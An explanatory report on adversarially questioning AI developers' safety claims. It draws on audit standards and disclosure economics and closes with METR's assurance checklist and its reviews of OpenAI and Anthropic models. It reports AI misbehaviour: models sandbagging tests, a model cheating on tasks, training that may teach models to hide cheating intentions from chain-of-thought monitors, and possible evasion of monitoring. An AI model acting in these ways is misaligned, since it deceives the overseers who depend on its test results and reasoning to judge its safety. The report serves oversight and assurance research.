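# Adversarial questioning of AI developers' safety claims

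## What developers report about their own safety and how outsiders can check it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also produce much of the evidence about whether those systems are safe. They design tests, run them and decide which results to publish. A self-report is any statement, written or spoken, that a developer makes about the safety of its own models or practices. Customers, insurers, governments and other outsiders who rely on self-reports need assurance, which is justified confidence that a safety claim is true. One way to get it is adversarial questioning, in which the questioner looks for places where a claim is false, incomplete or unsupported and presses the developer on them.

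Auditors of company accounts have long faced a similar difficulty, because managers know more about the business than anyone else and have reasons to present it well. The audit profession has therefore written rules about how much weight answers to auditors' questions carry as evidence. AI assessment has only the beginnings of such rules, so the audit rules are a useful place to start.

### Where the claims appear

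Developers make safety claims to outsiders in roughly six forms. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. A risk report is the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. One example is Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which was reviewed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A safety framework is a company's standing commitment about which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The other three forms are responses to outside questions, given on a questionnaire, in a staff interview, or in testimony to a legislature or court.

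An invented example shows how one fact can lose detail as it passes through all six. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. Its system card reports that the filter stopped 99% of test requests on the company's chat product. The risk report uses that figure to argue that overall risk is low. In its safety framework, the company promises not to release any model this capable without such a filter. On a questionnaire, it answers "yes" to a question about safeguards against biological misuse. An engineer explains in an interview how the filter works. The chief executive then tells a committee of legislators that the company has strong protections, without giving the figure or mentioning that it applied only to the chat product.

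*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors from evaluators, universities and policy institutes, surveyed outside assessment of AI developers as of December 2025. It found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often leave out how those evaluators worked. It also compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta against four categories of risk. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

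### Three ways a claim can fail

The claim about the filter might be false. Somebody may have miscopied a true figure of 79%, or somebody may have lied. Auditors treat the first as error and the second as fraud, but a reader of the system card is equally misinformed in both cases.

A true claim can also mislead by what it omits. Suppose the 99% is accurate for the chat product, but the company supplies a business partner with a version that has no filter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for several ways a sound finding about one part of a company can give a wrong picture of the whole. An assessor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. A company may keep the same model but relax a filter threshold or add a tool after the assessment, so the result no longer describes what people are using. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary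 chat may still help with it as one component of a system that chains many steps together. A company may also guard its public interface well but leave the servers that store the model exposed, so a thief could get the model without any of the safeguards.

Developers may also sincerely believe a safety claim that rests on thin evidence. The staff who tested the filter may have used only blunt requests in English, yet honestly expect it to handle disguised ones. Brundage and colleagues report similar problems across AI testing. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and some tests don't measure the property they are named after. Public documents rarely describe test conditions in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the results carry over to ordinary use.

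Questioning alone does rather little against a deliberate falsehood. A witness who knows the truth and lies consistently may well get through, unless the questioner has a record or another person's account that contradicts the answer. An honest error can also survive, because the speaker will repeat it in good faith. Questioning works much better against omissions. An outsider can't inspect a record that nobody has mentioned, but can ask whether any version of the model runs without the filter. Thin support is also fairly easy to expose, since a sincere speaker who is asked "how do you know?" has to give the basis for the claim. The questioner can then judge that basis, but only as far as their own expertise allows.

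### Asking, reading, watching and rerunning

Auditors use "inquiry" to mean seeking information from knowledgeable people, whether through formal written questions or informal conversation. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK Financial Reporting Council's standard on audit evidence, lists inquiry as one of several procedures. Others include inspection (examining records or physical assets), observation (watching other people carry out a process) and reperformance (independently carrying out a procedure that the company's staff performed first).

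For the filter, inquiry would mean asking the engineer in charge whether it runs on every product. Inspection would mean reading the configuration records and the checklist staff completed before release. Observation might mean sitting with the team that reviews suspicious requests. Reperformance would mean rerunning the company's test to see whether the result is again 99%.

The FRC offers some generalisations about which evidence deserves more weight, but warns that there are important exceptions. Evidence that an auditor gathers directly is more reliable than second-hand evidence, so watching staff apply a control is better than asking whether they apply it. Written evidence is more reliable than spoken evidence, so minutes taken during a meeting deserve more weight than somebody's later recollection of it. Independent sources are usually more reliable than internal ones, unless they lack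 knowledge of the matter. That exception matters a great deal in AI because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many outside assessors have the credibility that developers lack, but not the developers' access.

The alternatives to inquiry also have weaknesses. Observation covers only the time when it takes place, and people may behave differently when somebody is watching. AI models may pose a similar problem, since Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically on tests. The reliability of records depends on the company's control over how staff make and keep them. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies, requires auditors who use company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over both. Under the PCAOB's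 *AS 1105*, auditors also can't make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. For example, if ten employees all learned about the filter from one internal presentation, the other nine accounts would add very little to the first.

### Why an answer alone is not enough

The central rule in auditing is that questioning can be enough to disprove a claim but is much less often enough to establish one. The FRC accepts that inquiry may provide important evidence and may even reveal a misstatement, but says that inquiry alone ordinarily can't show that a material misstatement is absent or that a control works in practice. The PCAOB omits the qualifier "ordinarily" and says that inquiry of company personnel alone does not give an auditor enough evidence to conclude that a control is effective.

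Even an honest manager who believes that a control works, but has never checked it, gives the same answer as one who checked it yesterday.

Statements about intentions are hard to check because there may be little to examine besides the statements themselves. The FRC directs auditors to consider management's history of doing what it said it would do, its stated reasons for the chosen course, and its ability to follow that course. The same approach suits safety frameworks, which consist largely of promises. Testing a current model cannot establish that a company will hold back a future one, but outsiders can ask what happened the last time a commitment became hard to keep, and who inside the company has the authority to stop a release.

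Auditors also collect written representations, which are signed statements in which management confirms particular matters. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), these are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover, and receiving reliable ones does not reduce the other evidence an auditor must gather. *Obtaining written representations in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), guidance from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, repeats that they are not sufficient on their own. An archived version of the PCAOB's rule likewise treats management's representations as part of the evidence and "not a substitute" for the procedures needed to support an audit opinion.

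Auditors still collect written statements from management, partly to guard against omissions. The FRC reasoned in 2009 that an auditor could not conclude that management had handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it had. A request for a written statement may also make managers think harder than a spoken question would. A refusal is also informative. The auditor must discuss it with management, reconsider management's integrity, and reassess how far to trust everything else management has supplied. If the missing statement concerns management's basic responsibilities, including whether it provided all the information it had agreed to provide, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

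That last step gives a company a strong reason to answer a financial auditor's question, because the company needs the audit opinion. It is also the part that transfers least well to AI, since a developer that has volunteered for an assessment can often decline a question and lose little.

These standards are changing. The FRC published the current UK standard on representations, *ISA (UK) 580* (2025), in September of that year. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards behind the UK ones, is revising ISA 500. According to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board issued its draft in early August 2026 and will take comments until 15 December. It aims to have a final text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026).

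### Who does the asking

Independent evaluators such as METR do some of the outside checking. METR also uses an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a developer must confirm or deny with reasons. Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

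Both groups test models far more than they question people. In the survey by Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments mostly covered what models can do and how they tend to behave, and included relatively little on companies' risk governance or safety culture. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few collaborations with government institutes also covered internal documentation and the models' written reasoning. Developers took part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and evaluators relied on their goodwill for access.

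Regulators, legislators and courts can examine developers' safety claims using legal powers that vary by place and type of proceeding. Legislators can question executives at hearings. Courts can hear witnesses under oath and let the opposing side cross-examine them. Regulators work from laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which cover several of the risks in companies' own frameworks.

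Internal auditors can get at records and colleagues that no outsider knows about, but the company employs them. The FRC has said that when experts work for the company under audit, their employment always poses some threat to their objectivity, and safeguards can't wholly remove it. The same seems true of internal auditors.

### A proposal for auditing frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of frontier AI auditors who would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information for both jobs. By "frontier" AI they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They argue that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because some details are legitimately secret, such as how a model might help somebody make a biological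 weapon, and others need an expert to interpret them.

They would have private auditors do most of the auditing under public rules. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep pace with the technology, but should set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning that excessive self-certification and deference can let commercial pressure override safety concerns, as they say happened there. They also cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

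The proposal centres on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports and how much of that confidence still depends on the company's word. Auditors get deeper access at each higher level. "Black-box" access lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs, "white-box" access lets them examine its internal workings, and "grey-box" access falls between the two.

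| Level | Duration | Access | Work the auditor does | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the option of switching off safety filters; written representations, an organisation chart, attestations about training | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on the safeguards; document review; interviews with key staff about governance | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
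| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; safety documents, governance decisions and past incidents; staff across several functions | Reruns a sample of the company's own tests; looks for deliberate underperformance by models; compares decisions in practice with written policy | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment |
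| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs and computing accounts; authority to examine any area of concern | Ongoing oversight with extensive continuous monitoring | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to understand fully the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Verification that can detect active attempts at deception | Not yet feasible |

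Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

Judged by the rule on inquiry, AAL-1, the lowest level, looks weak in its evidence about the organisation. The auditor tests the AI system independently, but learns about the organisation from representations, interviews and documents the company provides. A financial auditor couldn't conclude from answers and signed statements alone that a control works, and the documents help only as far as somebody can test them. AAL-2 fixes much of this. The auditor reruns the company's tests, which is reperformance, and reads logs and decision records, which is inspection, so interview answers can be checked against other evidence. The auditor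 would also check statistically that the model under examination matches the one customers use. In the filter example, an AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding the partner's unfiltered version. Even so, according to the paper that proposes these levels, both lower levels are better at catching honest mistakes than intentional deception, and the levels designed to catch deception don't exist yet.

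Audits under the plan take money and staff time, more so at the higher levels. The paper acknowledges that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public stays exposed to the rest. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Their argument could still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to have people with less at stake examine the case for auditing. The paper also carries a notice that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so its long list of names is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

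## Why a question can bring out what a report leaves out

A reader who finds no mention of a test in a system card can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. Economists have studied this kind of silence since about 1980, mostly between sellers and buyers. They concluded early on that under the right conditions nobody gains by withholding information, so outsiders don't need to ask for it. Those conditions are hard to meet, but a good question can sometimes help meet one that would otherwise fail.

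### When silence counts against the speaker

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that the seller can't lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller gains nothing from being vague and may as well print the true number, even without any competitors.

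The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose results range from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and higher values meaning safer. Suppose also that every developer has a result, everyone knows this, and each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. If no developer published, readers would rate each one at the average, 0.5. Developers with results above 0.5 would then publish. The rest would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. The average would keep halving until only a developer with a result of zero had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

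In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires the buyer to be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". An ordinary reader of a system card can't verify that the developer has reported everything it knows.

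Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and a careful buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Suppose a developer has 20 test results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and room for five in its summary. The best five would average about 0.86, although the full set averages 0.5. If a questioner picked five results at random instead, their average would usually be much closer to 0.5.

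### How missing evidence gives cover

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when revealing it wouldn't hurt the business. One explanation is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information (Smith goes through the steps in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Managers who have none can't prove it, so those with bad news can keep quiet and appear to have none too.

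To put numbers on this, suppose a developer holds a test result with probability p, publishes it if it is at least t, and stays silent otherwise. There are then two kinds of silent developer. A share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and readers' best guess for them is 0.5. A share p × t have a result below t, and those results average t/2. Readers can't separate the two groups, so they rate every silent developer at the weighted average:

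[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, or else developers near the threshold would change their behaviour. Publishing earns a rating of t. Setting the average equal to t and multiplying out gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

When p is 0.5, t is about 0.41. A developer with a result of 0.1 keeps quiet, and readers rate it at 0.41. The hidden results average about 0.21, half of what readers assume. When p is 0.9, t falls to 0.24, because readers have more reason to suspect that a silent developer is hiding something. As p approaches 1, t approaches zero and the unravelling argument holds again.

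About 21% of developers hide a result when p is 0.5, and about 22% do when p is 0.9. The proportion hardly changes because more developers have a result to hide when p is 0.9, which offsets the lower threshold.

### Asking whether the test exists

Now suppose an auditor asks each silent developer "did you run this test?" and gets truthful answers. A developer that says yes reveals that it holds a result, so p is now 1 for that developer. Readers assume the worst until they see the result, so the developer may as well publish it. A developer that says no gets a rating of 0.5, up from 0.41, so honest developers without a result also benefit. Readers can treat a refusal to answer much like a yes, because a developer that hadn't run the test would gain by saying so.

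The auditor learns nothing by asking if developers can lie without consequences. Developers with results below 0.41 would answer no, along with those who really have no result. This is the same mix of developers that had stayed silent, so readers would rate them at 0.41 again.

Even a modest penalty for lying helps. Suppose a false "no" carries an expected loss of 0.1 on the same scale, counting both the chance of discovery and the damage that follows. With p at 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.41 to 0.32. At an expected loss of 0.5, nobody gains by lying. Legal penalties add to this loss, and so do records and colleagues that could contradict a false answer, because they make discovery more likely.

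The auditor doesn't need to find out every time whether the developer has information. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studied investors who only sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they were to know, the worse the information had to be for the firm to withhold it.

A developer can truthfully answer "yes" and still reveal little by saying that the result is too sensitive to share. Smith covers models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia from the early 1980s in which disclosure has a cost c. If every developer has a result and results are uniform from 0 to 1, the threshold t below which developers withhold results satisfies t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps every result below 0.2 hidden. Some of these costs are real, such as the risk that details could help somebody build a weapon. A confidential auditor can reduce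 them by inspecting the result and confirming it without publishing the details. Smith also cites research by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina on company conference calls, where managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, locations or times. The researchers attributed this to a wish to protect commercially valuable information.

A truthful "no" creates a different difficulty, because developers can choose not to test. When p is 0.5 and nobody asks questions, a developer that runs the test can expect an average rating of 0.59, since it publishes good results and hides bad ones, while a developer that doesn't run it gets 0.41. Once everyone answers truthfully, both can expect 0.5, and the test costs money. If developers tested only to impress readers, the question would remove their reason to test. They have other reasons, but an auditor who hears "no" should ask "why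 not?" and shouldn't assume an average result for a company that could easily have run the test.

### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The readers described so far draw inferences very well. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason this way in a laboratory game. Senders had private information about quality and could either report it verifiably or withhold it. Receivers then acted on the report or on its absence. According to the instructions, participants played for cash, and their earnings depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The researchers also recorded both sides' beliefs to compare what people expected with what they did.

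In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders withheld information. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, senders also disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

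When readers trust silent developers too much, developers with poor results can again hide them, even if every developer has a result. For example, if readers rate a silent developer at 0.3, every developer with a result below 0.3 stays silent, and the hidden results average only 0.15. Readers who never see those results have no obvious way to discover their mistake.

The experiment didn't involve AI safety reports, and professional auditors may be more suspicious than its participants were. The point about feedback is still worrying, because experimenters can tell players what a sender withheld, whereas someone who reads a system card may never find out. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". An auditor could do the same for readers of AI safety reports by listing the questions that a developer declined to answer.

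Some evidence also suggests that the theory is too pessimistic about companies. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith's possible explanations include a reputation for candour and fear of lawsuits. Both could matter to an AI developer that expects to face the same customers and regulators for years.

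### What a surviving answer is worth

If the developer does answer, and the answer holds up under questioning, outsiders can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much this should reassure them.

Suppose developers make 100 safety claims, 20 of which are false. Honest people sometimes answer badly under questioning, so assume that 95% of the true claims survive it, or 76 of 80. If half of the false claims also survive, 10 of the 86 surviving claims are false. The chance that a surviving claim is false is then 11.6%, down from 20% before the questioning. If the questioning is weaker and 90% of the false claims survive, 18 of the 94 surviving claims are false, or 19.1%, so the questioner has learned very little.

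| False claims that survive | Chance that a surviving claim is false | Chance that a failed claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 19.1% | 33.3% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern is general. Questioning provides assurance only to the extent that false claims fail it more often than true ones. Polite questions that any prepared spokesperson could answer don't distinguish true claims from false ones, and people ask them partly out of deference to the speaker. Hostile questioning doesn't help much either if it confuses honest witnesses. If it exposed half the false claims but also made 40% of the true ones fail, a surviving claim would still have a 17.2% chance of being false.

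A second round of questions can help a lot if it tests something new. If it exposed half of the remaining false claims, independently of the first round, and again let 95% of true claims through, the chance that a claim that passed both rounds was false would drop to about 6.5%. Asking the same people the same questions would help much less, because a false claim that passed once would probably pass again.

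### Choosing what to check

Questioners rarely have time to check everything they hear. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of two facts. The speaker knows both, wants the listener to say yes regardless of the truth, and faces no punishment for lying. The listener wants to say yes only when the facts justify it.

In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the listener should accept if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The best a listener can do while ignoring the speaker is to check one number and accept if it is at least ½, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the speaker choose which number to prove, and accepts only if it is at least ⅔, the error rate falls to one in six. Glazer and Rubinstein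 prove that no other method does better.

The speaker's choice is useful because a speaker with one strong number will point to it, while a speaker with two weak numbers has nothing good to show. The high bar limits how many speakers get through with one strong number and one terrible one. *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) describes a related method for hiring. Under certain conditions, a firm does better by letting the applicant pick one of several "evaluation tracks", including one aimed at people with stronger technical skills.

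This advice suits cases where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but AI safeguards often don't work that way. Suppose a developer must have good protection on both its chat product and its business product. Each may be good or bad, and the four combinations are equally likely. If the developer chooses which one to demonstrate, it will get approval whenever either is good, so the auditor will be wrong half the time. A result that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle implies that no method using a single check can get errors below one in four. Checking one product at random achieves that rate, but so does rejecting every claim, so the auditor needs to check both products.

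Random checks can also beat any predictable rule. In another of their examples, the speaker must show that at least two of three equally uncertain facts are favourable. The best predictable rule gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the speaker names two supposedly favourable facts and the listener checks one of them at random, the error rate falls to 3/16, or about 19%. An auditor could do the same with a developer's list of tests by asking the developer to commit to its answers before it learns which one the auditor will check.

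### When opposed advocates do better than a neutral inquirer

A decision-maker with limited time and knowledge can also have people with opposing interests produce the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this competition brings out all the relevant facts. If the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' motives, competition may be unnecessary, because scepticism alone can force disclosure. Competition doesn't generally make up for a lack of that knowledge or sophistication, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

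According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, everything comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A developer wants good safety results known, so somebody else must want bad ones known and be able to prove them. Critics and rival companies may have the motive, but they usually lack the developer's records. Rivals may also prefer not to expose a weakness that their own models share. Adding a critic therefore does little unless the critic also has access to those records.

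*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) deals with the effort it takes to find evidence. Paying investigators according to the decision that follows their search works badly when one person has to look for evidence on both sides. It is tempting to pay them this way because the decision is easy to see, while how carefully they searched is hard to see.

Suppose a regulator will restrict a model if shown evidence of danger, clear it if shown evidence of safety, and otherwise change nothing. A neutral investigator can search for either kind of evidence, and each search succeeds half the time. The investigator earns a fee whenever the evidence changes the regulator's decision. Searching only for danger earns the fee half the time. Searching for both also earns it half the time, because the regulator changes nothing if both are found, so the investigator has no financial reason to do the second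 search.

The job can instead be split between two advocates, one who earns a fee if the regulator restricts the model and one who earns a fee if the regulator clears it. Neither can earn a fee without searching, and if both search, each earns one a quarter of the time. If the fees are large enough to cover the work, both advocates will search.

The drawback of using advocates is that they have a strong incentive to hide evidence that helps the other side. Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found a similar trade-off among advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. Advisers who disagree more with the decision-maker have a stronger incentive to gather information, but they reveal less of what they find. The decision-maker still does best by choosing an adviser with at least some difference of opinion. An auditing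 team might therefore benefit from a member who doubts the developer's case, as long as colleagues can see everything that member finds.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Some claims by AI developers are easy to verify and others are close to impossible. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anybody with scales can check, with a doctor's statement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's claim that "Our safeguards are industry-leading" is more like the doctor's statement. A questioner can ask what test supports the claim, which version of the model the developer tested, and what it scored. The answers are more like the diamond's weight, provided that the questioner can see the logs, but they still won't establish that the test predicts what happens in ordinary use.

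Grossman suggested warranties for products whose quality is hard to verify but whose failures are visible. A seller of a reliable car can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can reasonably distrust a seller who offers less than full coverage. An auditor could ask whether an AI developer would compensate customers if a safeguard failed. This approach fails for the worst accidents, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

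Developers are not consistently punished for lying. In a voluntary assessment, a developer that gives a false answer mainly risks its reputation, and only if somebody finds out. Narrow questions help because they make it harder to give a vague but true answer. A company that disliked a test's result can truthfully say "we test extensively", but if somebody asks how many times it ran that test, it has to lie, refuse to answer or admit the number.

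Silence is also harder to interpret when a company has several audiences. A firm may prefer to disclose different things to investors and tax authorities, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018). Similarly, a high score for finding software flaws may attract customers and alarm regulators, so a developer that leaves it out isn't necessarily hiding what it regards as bad news. According to the post, uncertainty about the audience doesn't produce silence by itself, but it does weaken the inference that a missing result must be a poor one. Asking for the score directly avoids having to guess it from its absence.

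The least realistic assumption is that the questioner knows what to ask. "Did you run this test?" works only if the questioner has heard of the test, and developers often invent new ones internally. A broader question, such as "which safety tests did you run on this model and leave out of the system card?", covers tests that outsiders don't know about. But an engineer can honestly answer "none" without knowing that another team has many unreported results. The auditor should therefore ask someone with the authority to search the whole company's records, and ask how that person carried out the search.

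## Written questions and checklists of assumptions

Outsiders can list the facts their own conclusions depend on, even though they can't list every fact a developer might be holding back. METR built its assurance checklist on this idea.

### How the checklist works

An evaluator might conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous because it failed most of the long programming tasks in a test. The scores support that conclusion only if the model was trying and the developer has no internal tool that makes the same model perform much better. If the evaluator also read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating, that reasoning must be a reasonably accurate account of what the model was doing. The evaluator can't check these assumptions from the scores, but people at the company may know whether they are true.

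The evaluator therefore starts by writing these conditions down. The checklist in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has ten assumptions, one of them in four parts. METR chose assumptions it expected to be "load-bearing", meaning its assessment would be in doubt if they were false.

One item begins, "The model has not been observed to sandbag / play dumb". Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and if a model did it, low scores would be weak evidence of its real abilities. The item covers versions from partway through training as well as the finished model. The developer must also confirm that it ran monitoring that should have detected sandbagging. Otherwise, a company that had never looked for sandbagging could truthfully confirm the item.

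Another item states that the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering, "was not directly optimized to be legible, understandable, or approved by humans". Evaluators read this text for plans to cheat or deceive. During training, a program or another model scores what the model does, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a model loses points for writing that it intends to cheat, it may stop writing this but continue to cheat, and an evaluator who read the text would be wrongly reassured.

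Another assumption on the list is that there are no "surprising affordances or innovations" that METR hasn't heard about, such as a scratchpad shared by many copies of a model. Otherwise, METR might test a weaker setup than the one the company's staff use. In a catch-all item, the developer confirms that it has shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's capabilities could be.

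The developer then says whether it can confirm each assumption and briefly explains its answer. The explanation matters because a bare "yes" gives METR little to ask about. If an explanation is vague or surprising, METR asks for more detail, in writing or on a call.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the completed checklist. An engineer who knows that an answer is wrong can then object, and whoever drafts the answers knows that the engineer may read them. But METR later wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, and circulating the answers widely makes such people harder to find. It would be better to hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

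Finally, the evaluator tells readers which answers it couldn't verify. Small doubts about individual assumptions can add up. If ten independent assumptions each had a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 74%. Not every false assumption would necessarily overturn the conclusion, so readers also need to know which ones would.

### OpenAI's answers

METR first used the checklist in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credited OpenAI's answers with increasing the organisation's confidence that the test results and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. Readers had little chance to judge this for themselves because the public version left out details and specific language about the checklist, as Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online comment. He added that the redactions did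 not affect METR's conclusions.

METR was more open in its next evaluation, of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and published its key assumptions beside a summary of OpenAI's answers. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes. It then projected the trend forward on aggressive assumptions, which gave a worst case of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. Most reasonable versions of the projection stayed under 20 hours. METR judged that too low for either of the dangers it was studying: AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and AI systems surviving on their own outside human control. OpenAI's answers helped METR rule out several ways this reasoning could have gone wrong.

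The last column below gives what each answer, as METR summarised it, would still leave open.

| What METR needed to assume | OpenAI's answer, in summary | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | Indirect pressure |
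| The model is not much better than existing ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | Whether the same is true of the new model's reasoning |
| METR's results match OpenAI's own evidence | There is no known evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and OpenAI has shared any methods known to improve performance drastically | Problems nobody looked for, and methods that bring moderate gains |
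| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and security-critical work has some human oversight | How much oversight "some" means |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information | Almost everything, for an outside reader |

OpenAI's answers may have filled some of these gaps, since METR received more detail than it published. But METR said it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

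When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it already had a questionnaire from a pilot exercise, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to the questionnaire's key claims. OpenAI also gave METR direct access to the model's raw chain of thought, which is better evidence than a statement about it.

METR's own tests had meanwhile become harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks of about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust and relied partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which made its argument more dependent on information from the developer.

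METR also worried that future models might learn to evade a company's monitoring and so look better behaved than they were. It thought a traditional evaluation before release couldn't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator without that access can ask about the problem in a questionnaire but has no good way to check the reply.

### The answer Anthropic had to correct

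The clearest case of a written question changing a safety report comes from Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, the company drafted a report on sabotage risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, defined as the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) called the report an early pilot, and the company's safety framework did not yet depend on it.

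Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft on 20 August. It also shared an internal review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and staff from the two organisations talked in a joint Slack channel. METR sent the assurance checklist near the start. After reading the answers and the draft, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
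- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it
- how Anthropic had calculated the increase in computing power between models
- how far training could have affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

On the fourth subject, Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

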